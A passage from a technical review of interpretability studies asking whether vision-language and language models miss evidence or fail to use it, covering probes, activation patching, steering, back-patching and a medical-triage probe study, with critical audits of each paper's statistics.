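| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3% → 83.2% | +4.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 | +8.8 |

An eighth model, InternVL3.5-14B, went from 79.3% to 82.9%. These are net gains, without separate repair and damage rates.

The gains don't show that the models had already read the evidence. Highlighting changes the input so that the encoder gives other text less attention. Darkening the other lines on a receipt would therefore help a model that had failed to locate the right one. Restating a value near the question, as Karim and colleagues did, has the same ambiguity.

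Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models used too much memory, so Liu and colleagues took the highlighted regions for these models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The largest gain in the table therefore shows that LLaVA-NeXT-7B benefits from another model's attention.

The highlighted images also came with a different prompt, with an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction alone could increase exact matches when the answer is text in the image. Liu and colleagues tested an instruction to focus on the most relevant visual evidence and found that it changed average accuracy by less than one point in every model, but it didn't restrict the model to words from the picture.

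A rival method in the same comparison, which highlights regions using attention from the last layer only, nearly serves as a random-region control. In Gemma-3-4B, its regions matched the human boxes at about chance level (0.51), yet it raised the F1 score for word overlap by 5.9 points and exact matches by 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues' regions matched the boxes at 0.80, and their method raised F1 by 7.3 points and exact matches by 4.6 points. Highlighting the right place seems to matter, but some of the improvement doesn't depend on it.

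### A fifth leg and a fourth stripe

Altered pictures of familiar things make it easier to see what a model answers when it doesn't use the evidence in the image. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) added a leg to 91 animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a ring to the Audi logo, among other changes, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to count the legs, stripes, rings and so on. All five models counted correctly in the unaltered pictures.

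The models averaged 2.1% accuracy on the altered animals, and 94.1% of their answers gave the usual number of legs. They averaged 6.1% on logos, where 93.0% of answers gave the familiar number. Across all seven kinds of picture, which also included flags, chess positions and optical illusions, the models were right 17.1% of the time and gave the expected wrong answer 75.7% of the time. GPT-5 did better overall, at 30.7%, but reached only 4.8% on animals. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.8% of the time, so the changes were visible.

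Vo and colleagues also plotted the last layer's attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one example, the model attended strongly to all five rings of the altered Audi logo and answered "4". They show several such heatmaps but don't report how often this happened.

Recognising the subject seems to influence the answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%, and printing the subject's name above the picture lowered it by 4.5 points. Vo and colleagues conclude that the models' prior knowledge overrides the image. But a model that never located a dog's fifth leg would probably also answer "4", so we can't tell from that answer alone whether the model failed to locate the leg or failed to use it.

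A probe gives stronger evidence that the leg count was available. Vo and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals in LLaVA-OneVision, a small model that answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged ones. The third column shows a control task with four or five plain rectangles.

| | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
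| Probe after the projection | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The bound used for Lu and colleagues' probe applies here too. The model is wrong on 50.3% of the animals and the last-layer probe on 10.9%, so the probe must be right on at least 78% of the animals the model gets wrong.

But Vo and colleagues averaged the hidden states over tokens before training the probe. The leg count may have been in the image tokens without reaching the token where the answer forms. The probe may also have relied on traces of editing instead of the leg count, because an image generator had added the fifth leg to the five-legged animals and the other images were unedited.

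The rectangles have no familiar number that the model could recall instead of counting, and it still got a third of them wrong. Prior knowledge therefore can't explain all of its difficulty with counting.

Models trained to point at objects did much better on the animals. Moondream-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters and lists the coordinates of each item before counting them, was right 74.4% of the time. Molmo-72B was right 48.9% of the time overall and 90.1% of the time when it pointed. Molmo chose when to point, so the pictures where it did may have been easier, but the results suggest that locating every leg was a large part of the problem.

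### Patching and steering the image tokens

Several experiments from 2026 intervene inside the network. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied recoloured objects, such as a blue banana that a model describes as yellow. In all ten models tested, a probe could decode the visible colour from early layers, and the probe was about as confident when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

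They then ran nine of the models on a picture with the usual colour and copied the hidden states from that run into the run with the recoloured picture. Copying the states of all tokens changed 60 to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Copying only the states of the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models. Copying only those of the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, and copying only those of the last token changed at most 1%. At the layers they tested, the answer therefore still depended on what later heads would read from the image tokens.

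Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat this as causal support for the view that models detect the right colour but prior knowledge overrides it. The patch doesn't test that view, because it replaces the image tokens of a blue banana with those of a yellow one, which makes "yellow" the right answer for the input the later layers receive. It also changes answers that were originally correct. No answer changed in the opposite direction, but none of the copied states came from a picture with an unusual colour, so nothing in them would have caused such a change.

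Their steering experiment does address natural errors. They took the average hidden state for recoloured pictures, subtracted the average for normal ones, and added the difference to every token. Because the same vector is used for every picture, it can't contain the answer to any particular one. On 293 new pictures, the results at each model's best layer were:

| Model | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
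|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6 of 41 | 2 of 252 | 86.0% → 87.4% |
| InternVL2 | 16 of 48 | 6 of 245 | 83.6% → 87.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 11 of 34 | 1 of 259 | 88.4% → 91.8% |

The damage is small, but choosing the best of five layers on the same pictures used for testing probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The best layers were also early. In InternVL2, steering at layer 3 gained 3.4 points, while steering at layer 26, where the visible colour normally overtakes the usual one, gained at most 0.3. Steering early changes the image tokens before later heads read them, so it may work by making the colour easier to locate.

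Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied runs in which models wrongly answered whether an object was present in a photo. Using the logit lens, Zhang found that the right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer in 68 to 91% of errors, depending on the model. Yet patching in hidden states from other runs almost never corrected the answer. It never worked in two models, and in the third it worked in at most 1 in 50 attempts at any site. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer doesn't influence the output.

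This result is uninformative because Zhang copied states only from runs in which the model correctly gave the opposite answer to the one it should have given here. If the right answer is "yes" and the model answers "no", the copied states come from runs that correctly answered "no", so the patch pushes the model towards the error it has already made.

There is also reason to doubt that the middle layers encoded the right answer. A middle layer favoured "yes" in 95 to 100% of the cases where the models wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of the cases where they wrongly answered "yes". The middle layers may therefore favour "yes" whatever the photo shows.

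In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) provide the most specific evidence about how prior knowledge enters an answer. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. The models did well on the first question, but they often answered the second with the visible colour too, and their accuracy on it was only 18 to 56%. With recoloured objects, then, the image often overrides prior knowledge, which is the reverse of the pattern with extra legs. An extra leg may be much easier to miss because it takes up only a few patches and requires counting, while a colour covers the whole object.

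Lietzow and colleagues found that 2.5 to 4.8% of attention heads brought in the usual colour. Switching these heads off changed 68 to 96% of answers about the usual colour to the visible one, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers about the visible colour. They used only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, so this explains how a model can answer from prior knowledge when it should, but not why it does so when asked about the visible colour.

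The same ablation could test natural errors. If a model calls a blue banana yellow but answers "blue" when these heads are switched off, the prior knowledge they supplied was necessary for the error. To establish a use failure, one would also have to show that "blue" reached the last token while these heads were on, since other heads might bring it there only when they are off.

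## Recognising an entity too late to recall facts about it

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. A transformer applies its layers to each token once, in a fixed order. If a model identifies Lennon in layer 15 but can recall whom a person married only in layers 3 to 10, it identifies him too late to recall Ono.

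Such an error is hard to classify as either a locating failure or a use failure. A probe on layer 15 would find "John Lennon" even though the answer was wrong, which looks like a use failure. But the name never reached the layers that could have turned it into "Yoko Ono". If those layers count as the part of the network that forms the answer, this is a locating failure. Either way, the probe doesn't support a "knows but misreports" diagnosis, because John Lennon is not the answer and the model may never have computed the answer in that run.

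### Back-patching a two-step question

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-step questions from facts in Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they removed questions it could answer from "The spouse of the performer is", because it might be guessing a famous name, or from "The spouse of Imagine is", because it might be linking the song directly to Yoko Ono. They counted a wrong answer as a failure only if the model answered both steps correctly when asked separately.

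The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to see when a model had identified the *bridge entity*, here John Lennon. It copies a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at the word "Imagine" in layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and in layer 11.9 when it failed. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

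*Back-patching* tests the explanation more directly. Suppose the model gets the Imagine question wrong, and its hidden state at the word "Imagine" encodes John Lennon by layer 12:

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at "Imagine" in layer 12.
2. Run the same prompt again, but put the saved state at "Imagine" in layer 4.
3. Run the remaining layers. From layer 5 on, they now process John Lennon instead of a song title, and the last token can read the result.

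If the model now answers "Yoko Ono", it had everything it needed for the answer except the right timing. The saved state comes from the failing run itself, so the method adds no outside evidence. Biran and colleagues tried it at the last token of the first step ("Imagine") and at the last token of the prompt ("is"). They repaired these shares of the failures:

| Model | Patch at "Imagine" | Patch at "is" |
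|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These counts are generous because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer just by disturbing the model, 39% of questions would count as repaired. The attempts are not independent, so the real risk is smaller, but the main results include no random patches to measure it. However, the successful pairs followed a pattern. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, for example, they mostly ran from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

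Back-patching also kept 100% of right answers, counting an answer as kept if at least one pair of layers left it intact. Measuring how often back-patching damages right answers would require choosing the pair in advance. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to run a model, because only some pairs work for any given question.

### Too late, too weak or missing

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reused these questions and divided the failures into two groups. Suppose a model can't name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship. The failure belongs to the first group if the model can get from Russia to Moscow in at least one other two-step question, and to the second if it can't in any. The table shows how often Patchscopes found the bridge entity (Russia in this example) at the last token of the prompt in LLaMA 3 8B, and the average layer where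 it first appeared.

| | Right answers | Failures, second step works elsewhere | Failures, second step never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity found | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| First layer | 13.2 | 9.8 | 21.1 |

The last column partly confirms Biran and colleagues' account, since the bridge entity appeared very late when it appeared at all. But the entity was usually missing, which suggests a locating failure. Copying the hidden state from the end of the first step to the last token usually repaired more of these failures than back-patching did.

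The middle column doesn't fit the account. In these cases, the bridge entity reached the last token earlier than it did for right answers, yet back-patching worked best. Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal was present but too weak to trigger the second step, which would be a use failure. A successful back-patch is therefore poor evidence that the first step came too late. Back-patching also sends the state through some layers twice, and the extra processing may explain its success.

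In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models work through the steps in order. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer could be decoded at the last token in layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject of the question in layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select the answer. However, they found no reversal in two-step questions, the only kind that Biran and colleagues studied.

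Timing may also matter less than how a model represents the bridge entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes that the second step works only if the model represents the entity similarly wherever it comes up. It tested this by replacing the bridge entity's hidden state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a one-step fact, and tracking how often the model still answered correctly as training went on. The results supported the proposal.

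How often models combine two facts also depends on the kind of entity that links them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the best models combined two known facts 80% of the time when this bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Late recognition could explain this gap only if models recognise years much later than countries.

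Letting lower layers read what higher layers have computed at other tokens does seem to help. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that a mechanism that does this, called "back-attention", substantially improved accuracy on multi-step questions.

### People and places in pictures

A question about a picture can require the same two steps. A vision-language model might be shown a photo of Robin Williams and asked who the person's spouse is. It has to recognise him and then recall a fact that the photo doesn't show, so attending to the right part of the image is not enough.

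In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024), Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues built PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. They asked each model to name the entity in each picture and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked factual questions about these entities, once with the picture and once with the name.

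| Model | Entities named | Accuracy with picture | Accuracy with name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (CLIP encoder) | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (SigLIP encoder) | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% |

When asked for a spouse or parent, the models often named the person in the picture instead. This suggests that in those runs they had recognised the person but failed to recall the fact. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) found that accuracy was lower with pictures than with text in every model and dataset it tested. The gap was widest for handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 98.66% with text to 31.28% with the picture.

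To find out when a model reads an entity's identity from the image tokens, Cohen and colleagues asked it to name the entity in one picture and, at a single layer, replaced all the image tokens' hidden states with those from another picture. When they did this at any layer up to 14 of 32, LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the entity in the second picture. When they did it around layer 20, the model switched to naming the first, so it had already read the identity by then. The switch came around layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP and layer 24 with CLIP. That leaves the models between 8 and 15 layers to recall a fact.

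This gives only the latest point at which recognition could have happened, because the image tokens may have encoded the entity's identity long before the other tokens finished drawing information from them. Cohen and colleagues therefore froze the image tokens, copying their states from an early layer into every later layer up to layer 20. With the states frozen from the first layer, LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP still named almost half of the entities, and the CLIP version named over 30%.

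If late recognition caused the accuracy gap between questions with and without the entity's name, the gap should be smaller for entities that a model can recognise from early layers. It was slightly larger. Naming the entity added 18.2 points for early-recognised entities and 15.4 for the others with CLIP, and 18.3 and 17.0 with SigLIP. But the models also knew more about the early-recognised entities. As a share of accuracy with the name, the loss was 41% for early-recognised entities and 44% for the others with CLIP, and 44% and 50% with SigLIP, so early recognition helped a little on that measure. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity was in the image tokens but did not reach the question's tokens early enough, which would make this a locating failure.

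### Comparing a model with the language model inside it

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. They compared each of 14 vision-language models with the language model it was built from or, if there was no separate language model, with itself reading text. Each model answered 1,000 questions about entities that it had identified correctly from a picture. Eleven did worse with the picture than with text. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 30% to 19% and LLaVA-MORE-8B from 41% to 23%, while Gemma-3-12B scored 40% both ways. Four of the eleven drops were 2 to 4 points, so chance may explain some of them.

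They then estimated how much each layer contributed to right answers. The original language models relied on the early layers at the tokens of the entity's name and the middle to late layers at the last token. The three LLaVA models they examined relied only on the middle to late layers when given a picture. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or no gap, relied on both sets of layers.

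Venhoff and colleagues found the same division using probes trained to identify 50 kinds of object from the average hidden state of the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, the probes' accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply between the middle and late ones. In Gemma and Qwen, it was high in all layers. Because the probes used the question's tokens and not the image tokens, they measured when the object's identity reached the question's tokens. The results therefore fit Cohen and colleagues' suggestion about late transport.

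A causal test used 100 questions per LLaVA model that the model got wrong and its original language model got right. Patching the language model's early MLP outputs at the entity's name into the LLaVA model repaired 35% of these errors on average. Patching the same outputs in at random positions repaired 16%.

The comparison is biased in favour of the 35% because Venhoff and colleagues chose each position by estimating where the patch would most favour the language model's answer, which was always correct in this set. The patch also brings in information about the named entity from another run, much as an oracle evidence test does. The result shows that the later layers can use early recall when the patch supplies it, but not that the failing run had recognised the entity.

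Back-patching would be better evidence because it uses only the failing run's own states, but it repaired just 13%, slightly less than the random patches. A lower rate than Biran and colleagues found was to be expected, because they accepted any pair of layers that worked, while Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed set for each model. Still, this was the most direct test of whether recognition came too late, and the result did not support that explanation.

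Back-patching did worse still on pictures of text. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, back-patched image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, which often answers questions about a pictured passage wrongly even though it can transcribe the passage. Even the best layer combination, chosen on the test questions themselves, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Shi also mentions earlier work in which back-patching recovered about a third of the gap on general image tasks.

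### Writing the name down first

If a model first writes "This is the Perito Moreno Glacier", the name becomes part of its context, and the model can process it from the first layer on when computing later tokens. Venhoff and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that asked the models to reason in writing before they answered. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points with pictures and 3.9 points with names across the 14 models.

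| Model | Picture | Picture, with reasoning | Name, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19% | 18% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28% | 37% | 45% |
| Pixtral-12B | 36% | 48% | 45% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 56% | 71% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 46% | 41% |

Written reasoning closed or nearly closed the gap for both Pixtral models. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers. Gemma-3-12B gained 6 points although it had no gap to close, so written reasoning must also help in other ways.

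Shi's experiments separate reading the words from reasoning about them. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed pictures of short passages without seeing the question. On questions where it had read the answer correctly, it scored 66.4% from its own transcript and 55.7% from the picture. GPT-6.1 had a gap of only 3.6 points on a smaller set of questions, and Gemini 4, which reasons before it answers, had no gap.

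### Sorting the errors with a series of tests

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tried to tell these failures apart question by question. They used 4,863 questions from PopVQA and 2,116 about plant and animal species from a collection called iNaturalist. They had already removed every question that any of their four models could answer with a blank white image. Each model then went through a series of tests, which they call an *attribution tree*:

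1. *Recognition.* The model sees a moth and has to say yes to "Is the insect in the image a Pale Tussock Moth?" and no to the same question about three other insects. If it gets any of the four wrong, the label is "unknown entity".
2. *Degraded images.* For entities that pass, the experimenters make the picture worse in up to four stages, with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution. They repeat only the question with the true name. The first picture that the model no longer recognises becomes an example of a "visual-evidence failure".
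3. *The original question.* With the clear picture, the model answers "What area is this insect native to?" A right answer counts as a success.
4. *The question with the name.* If the answer was wrong, the model gets the same picture and a question that names the moth. The label is "unrecallable fact" if it now answers correctly, and "unknown fact" if it doesn't.

The late recognition that Cohen and Venhoff describe should show up as unrecallable facts. Leaving out the degraded pictures, the four models (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) fell into these ranges:

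| Outcome | Species | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Success | up to 20.8% | up to 34.9% |

Based on these ranges, naming the entity fixed 17 to 30% of the errors that remained after recognition for species, and 28 to 36% for PopVQA. The models still failed on most of these questions when given the name. A question that would fail for two reasons gets only one label, and the order of the tests determines which, as the order of repairs determined the blame in the first section's example.

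Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict each branch before the model wrote anything. They scored the probes with PR-AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones. A random ranking scores roughly the percentage of cases that are positive.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Unknown entity or degraded picture | 97.0 | 31.4 |
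| Right or wrong after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unrecallable or unknown fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probes for the first two rows worked best on the hidden state of the last image token, and the probes for the other two worked best on the last eight tokens of the prompt. The last row has the lowest score, and Vo and colleagues call its signal weak. That probe scored 50.8 when trained on PopVQA and tested on species.

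However, two of the random scores look wrong. Vo and colleagues made unknown entities and degraded pictures equally common, so a random ranking in the second row should score about 50. In the last row, unknown facts far outnumber unrecallable ones, so the random score should be far from 50. The two scores may be swapped in the table. If so, the probe for factual access would be about 22 points above chance instead of 4.

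### Matching the remedy to the predicted failure

Vo and colleagues used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, which GPT-5 carried out:

- For a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 restored the picture.
- For an unknown entity, it named and briefly described the entity.
- For an unrecallable fact, the tested model named the entity itself, and GPT-5 wrote that name into the question without adding any facts.
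- For an unknown fact, GPT-5 supplied one to three facts relevant to the question.

The tested model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points across models and datasets. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 6.3% to 45.6% on species and from 30.1% to 64.3% on PopVQA.

These gains are weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. In most settings, the largest share came from questions labelled as unknown facts, for which GPT-5 could supply the answer or something close to it. Such help might work just as well on questions with any other label. Another part came from undoing damage that the experimenters had done to the pictures. Vo and colleagues report no comparison with assigning remedies at random or giving every question the relevant facts, so the benefit of matching remedies to diagnoses remains unmeasured.

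They describe the labels as "operational diagnostics" and warn that the labels do not establish what caused a failure. A model may pass the recognition test even if its idea of the entity is too coarse to answer the factual question. Naming the entity also may not fully separate a missing fact from a failure to recall it.

### A recognition test that supplies the name

In the first test, the question is whether the insect is a Pale Tussock Moth, so the model doesn't have to produce the name. A model that says yes at random with probability *p* passes all four questions with probability $p(1-p)^3$, which is at most about 10.5%, so partial recognition is a bigger concern than guessing. A model that could tell only that a building is a Chinese palace might accept "Mukden Palace" and reject three landmarks drawn at random from the rest of the world.

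Whether a model must name an entity or only answer yes or no seems to affect how often it passes a recognition test. Cohen and colleagues required the name, and even their best model, Qwen2-VL, named only 3,143 of the 15,395 entities (20%). In Vo and colleagues' yes/no version, 77 to 91% of the PopVQA questions passed. Vo and colleagues used newer models and a filtered sample, so the results are not directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

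Shi found a similar difference between confirming an answer and producing it. Two models that normally reason in writing answered questions about pictures of text, with their reasoning replaced by a single name or phrase. They gave this as their answer 90% and 94% of the time when it was correct, but only 23% and 37% of the time when it was a wrong answer from the same passage. Even on questions that their own reasoning had got wrong, they answered correctly 69% and 81% of the time when given the correct answer, compared with 18% and 19% with no reasoning.

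A name may also change how a model processes an image. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models had to match a marked point in one image to one of four regions in another. They did much better when the marked thing had a name, even though their hidden states contained enough information to match the nameless things too. Teaching the models made-up names for the nameless things removed the difference.

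This affects the category of unrecallable facts most. Suppose a model can confirm "Pale Tussock Moth" but would never produce the name unaided. It passes the recognition test, fails the original question, and succeeds when the question names the moth. The tree then classifies this as a failure to recall a known fact, although the model had not identified the moth when it answered. The 13 to 21% in this category may therefore include many ordinary recognition failures.

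Vo and colleagues could check this with answers they already collect, because they ask the model what is in the picture before rewriting a question. They could count only the unrecallable facts about entities that the model names correctly at that point, which would exclude the cases where it needed the name. But the model names the entity in a separate run, so it could still have failed to identify the entity while answering the factual question.

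## Medical triage and trivia: accurate probes, failed corrections

In medical triage, a model must decide yes or no whether a message describes a danger that someone must act on, and the evidence is in the message. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models miss such dangers even when a probe can detect them, and whether four interpretability methods could correct the misses.

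The study used 400 messages. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these described a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. The other 200 were real messages about patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and 12 described a hazard. Three physicians set the correct label for whether a message described a hazard. A model was instructed to assess each message for hazards and replied in its own words. A program counted the reply as a warning if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "call your doctor".

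Qwen2.5-7B gave warnings for 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and false alarms for 40 of the 256 harmless messages. Basu and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of the model's 28 layers to predict the physicians' label from the hidden states, averaged over all input tokens. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it would score a random hazard above a random harmless message 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1% sensitivity from the 98.2% AUROC and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

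### Four ways of correcting the misses

*Concept steering* requires a model built for it. Steerling-8B, which caught 51 of the 144 hazards, computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 medical concepts, then adds up the concepts' vectors, weighted by these strengths. Experimenters can overwrite any strength. For each message, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts whose strengths differed most between caught and missed hazards, and set all 20 to a fixed value. They report that zero, which switches the concepts off, worked best. Switching off random concepts worked about as well.

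Before the switching, the chosen concepts had almost the same average strength for caught hazards (0.053) as for missed ones (0.051). Basu and colleagues sampled the replies at random instead of always taking the most likely word, so even a tiny disturbance could lead to a different reply. That may explain why both kinds of switching changed so many results.

*Sparse-autoencoder steering* uses a second network, trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of many features, only some of which are active at once. Basu and colleagues trained one on layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B and found 3,695 features that differed between hazards and harmless messages. They set the 20 strongest to their average level in caught hazards, or to twice that level, and rebuilt the hidden state from the features, but no result changed.

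They suggest that information bypassed the edited layer through the residual stream. That can't be right if the edit covered every token, because the later layers would then have no other input. Those layers may not have responded to the edit, or the edit may never have taken effect. Rebuilding a hidden state from features is inexact and would normally change at least a few replies. A positive control showing that the same code can change some other behaviour would have settled this, but they report none.

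They call their method *activation patching*, but this report calls it steering. They subtracted the average hidden state at the last token for missed hazards from the average for caught ones, scaled the difference to length 1 and added a multiple of it at layer 22. They chose that layer because the logit lens showed that the ranks of words such as "911" and "ambulance" differed most between caught and missed hazards there.

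Their *truthfulness separator vector* is the same kind of difference, added at layer 23, where the probe was best. The results were:

| Intervention | Misses repaired | Hits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
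| Layer 22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The first two rows cover only the physician-written messages. The best result, a repair rate of 24% and a damage rate of 6%, came at layer 23 with strength 10. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at that strength. At strength 5, the layer 23 vector had a net gain of 10 messages, compared with a net loss of 6 for the random one, so the direction probably matters.

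The net gain of 15 at strength 10 still overstates the benefit. Basu and colleagues built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they don't report its effect on harmless messages. The vector is the same for every message, so it may only make the model more likely to raise an alarm, whether or not the message is dangerous. Before steering, Qwen2.5-7B correctly gave no warning for 216 harmless messages. If steering caused false alarms for 7% of these, the gain of 15 would disappear.

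### Auditing the 53-point gap

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the messages, while sensitivity also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a probe gives hazards scores spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 and every harmless message a score below 0.5. Its AUROC is 1, but if it raises an alarm only above 0.75, its sensitivity is 50%. Subtracting sensitivity from AUROC, as Basu and colleagues do, would give a gap of 50 points even though both numbers come from the same probe.

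It is fairer to compare the probe and the model by accuracy. The layer 23 probe classified 96.3% of the messages correctly. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 70.3% (65 hazards and 216 harmless messages), which is 26 points lower.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the program that checked the replies against a list of warning phrases. The instructions said that a care coordinator had shared the patient's message, so the model often wrote about the patient in the third person, and the list did not include warnings such as "Contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list, Qwen2.5-7B's sensitivity rose from 0.451 to 0.729 (105 of the 144 hazards), so about half of the 79 original misses were warnings that the program had failed to recognise. Broader lists can also add false alarms, which rose from 78 to 85 for Steerling-8B.

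Another 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, for example when someone else asks about a patient. A sensible reply to such a message might not mention a doctor or an emergency, and the original list would then count it as a miss.

Basu and colleagues argue that the parser did not bias their comparison of steered and unsteered replies, since they applied it to both. But they also used its results to sort the messages they built the steering vectors from. If half of the "missed" hazards had third-person warnings, the difference between the two averages may partly encode how the model phrases a warning. Some of the 19 repairs could then be changes of wording, from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor".

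### A shortcut through the source of the messages

The physician-written messages contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless messages. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising who wrote a message. Someone who called every physician-written message a hazard and every real one harmless would have a true-positive rate of 132/144 and a false-positive rate of 68/256. For a yes/no guess like this, with ties counted as half,

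$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.917 - 0.266}{2} \approx 0.83$$

The same guess would be right on 80% of the messages, well above Qwen2.5-7B's 70.3% with the original parser.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the probe's performance within each source, but the overall AUROC sets a limit. It compares every hazard with every harmless message, which makes 36,864 pairs:

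| Hazard | Harmless message | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | Real | 24,816 |
| Physician-written | Physician-written | 8,976 |
| Real | Real | 2,256 |
| Real | Physician-written | 816 |

An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe put about 660 pairs in the wrong order. Even if all of these were among the 11,232 pairs from the same source, the probe would have ordered 94% of those pairs correctly, so the source of the messages can't explain the whole result. But if all the mistakes were among pairs of real messages, the probe would have ordered only about 71% of those pairs correctly.

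The shortcut matters more for probe accuracy on failures. The layer 23 probe made 15 errors, so it was right on at least 64 (81%) of the 79 hazards that the model missed. But 70 of those 79 hazards were physician-written, so guessing by source would be right on 89% of them. The probe's accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that the model had detected these hazards internally.

The probe may also rely very little on the model's own processing. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0 and 0.954 at layer 3. An average of these early hidden states is close to a list of the words in the message. A baseline classifier trained on word counts alone would show how much the language model adds, but Basu and colleagues do not report one.

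A missed hazard could still be a failure to locate evidence. The hazard probe, like the probe for five-legged animals, averages over many tokens, so it may detect evidence that never reached the last token.

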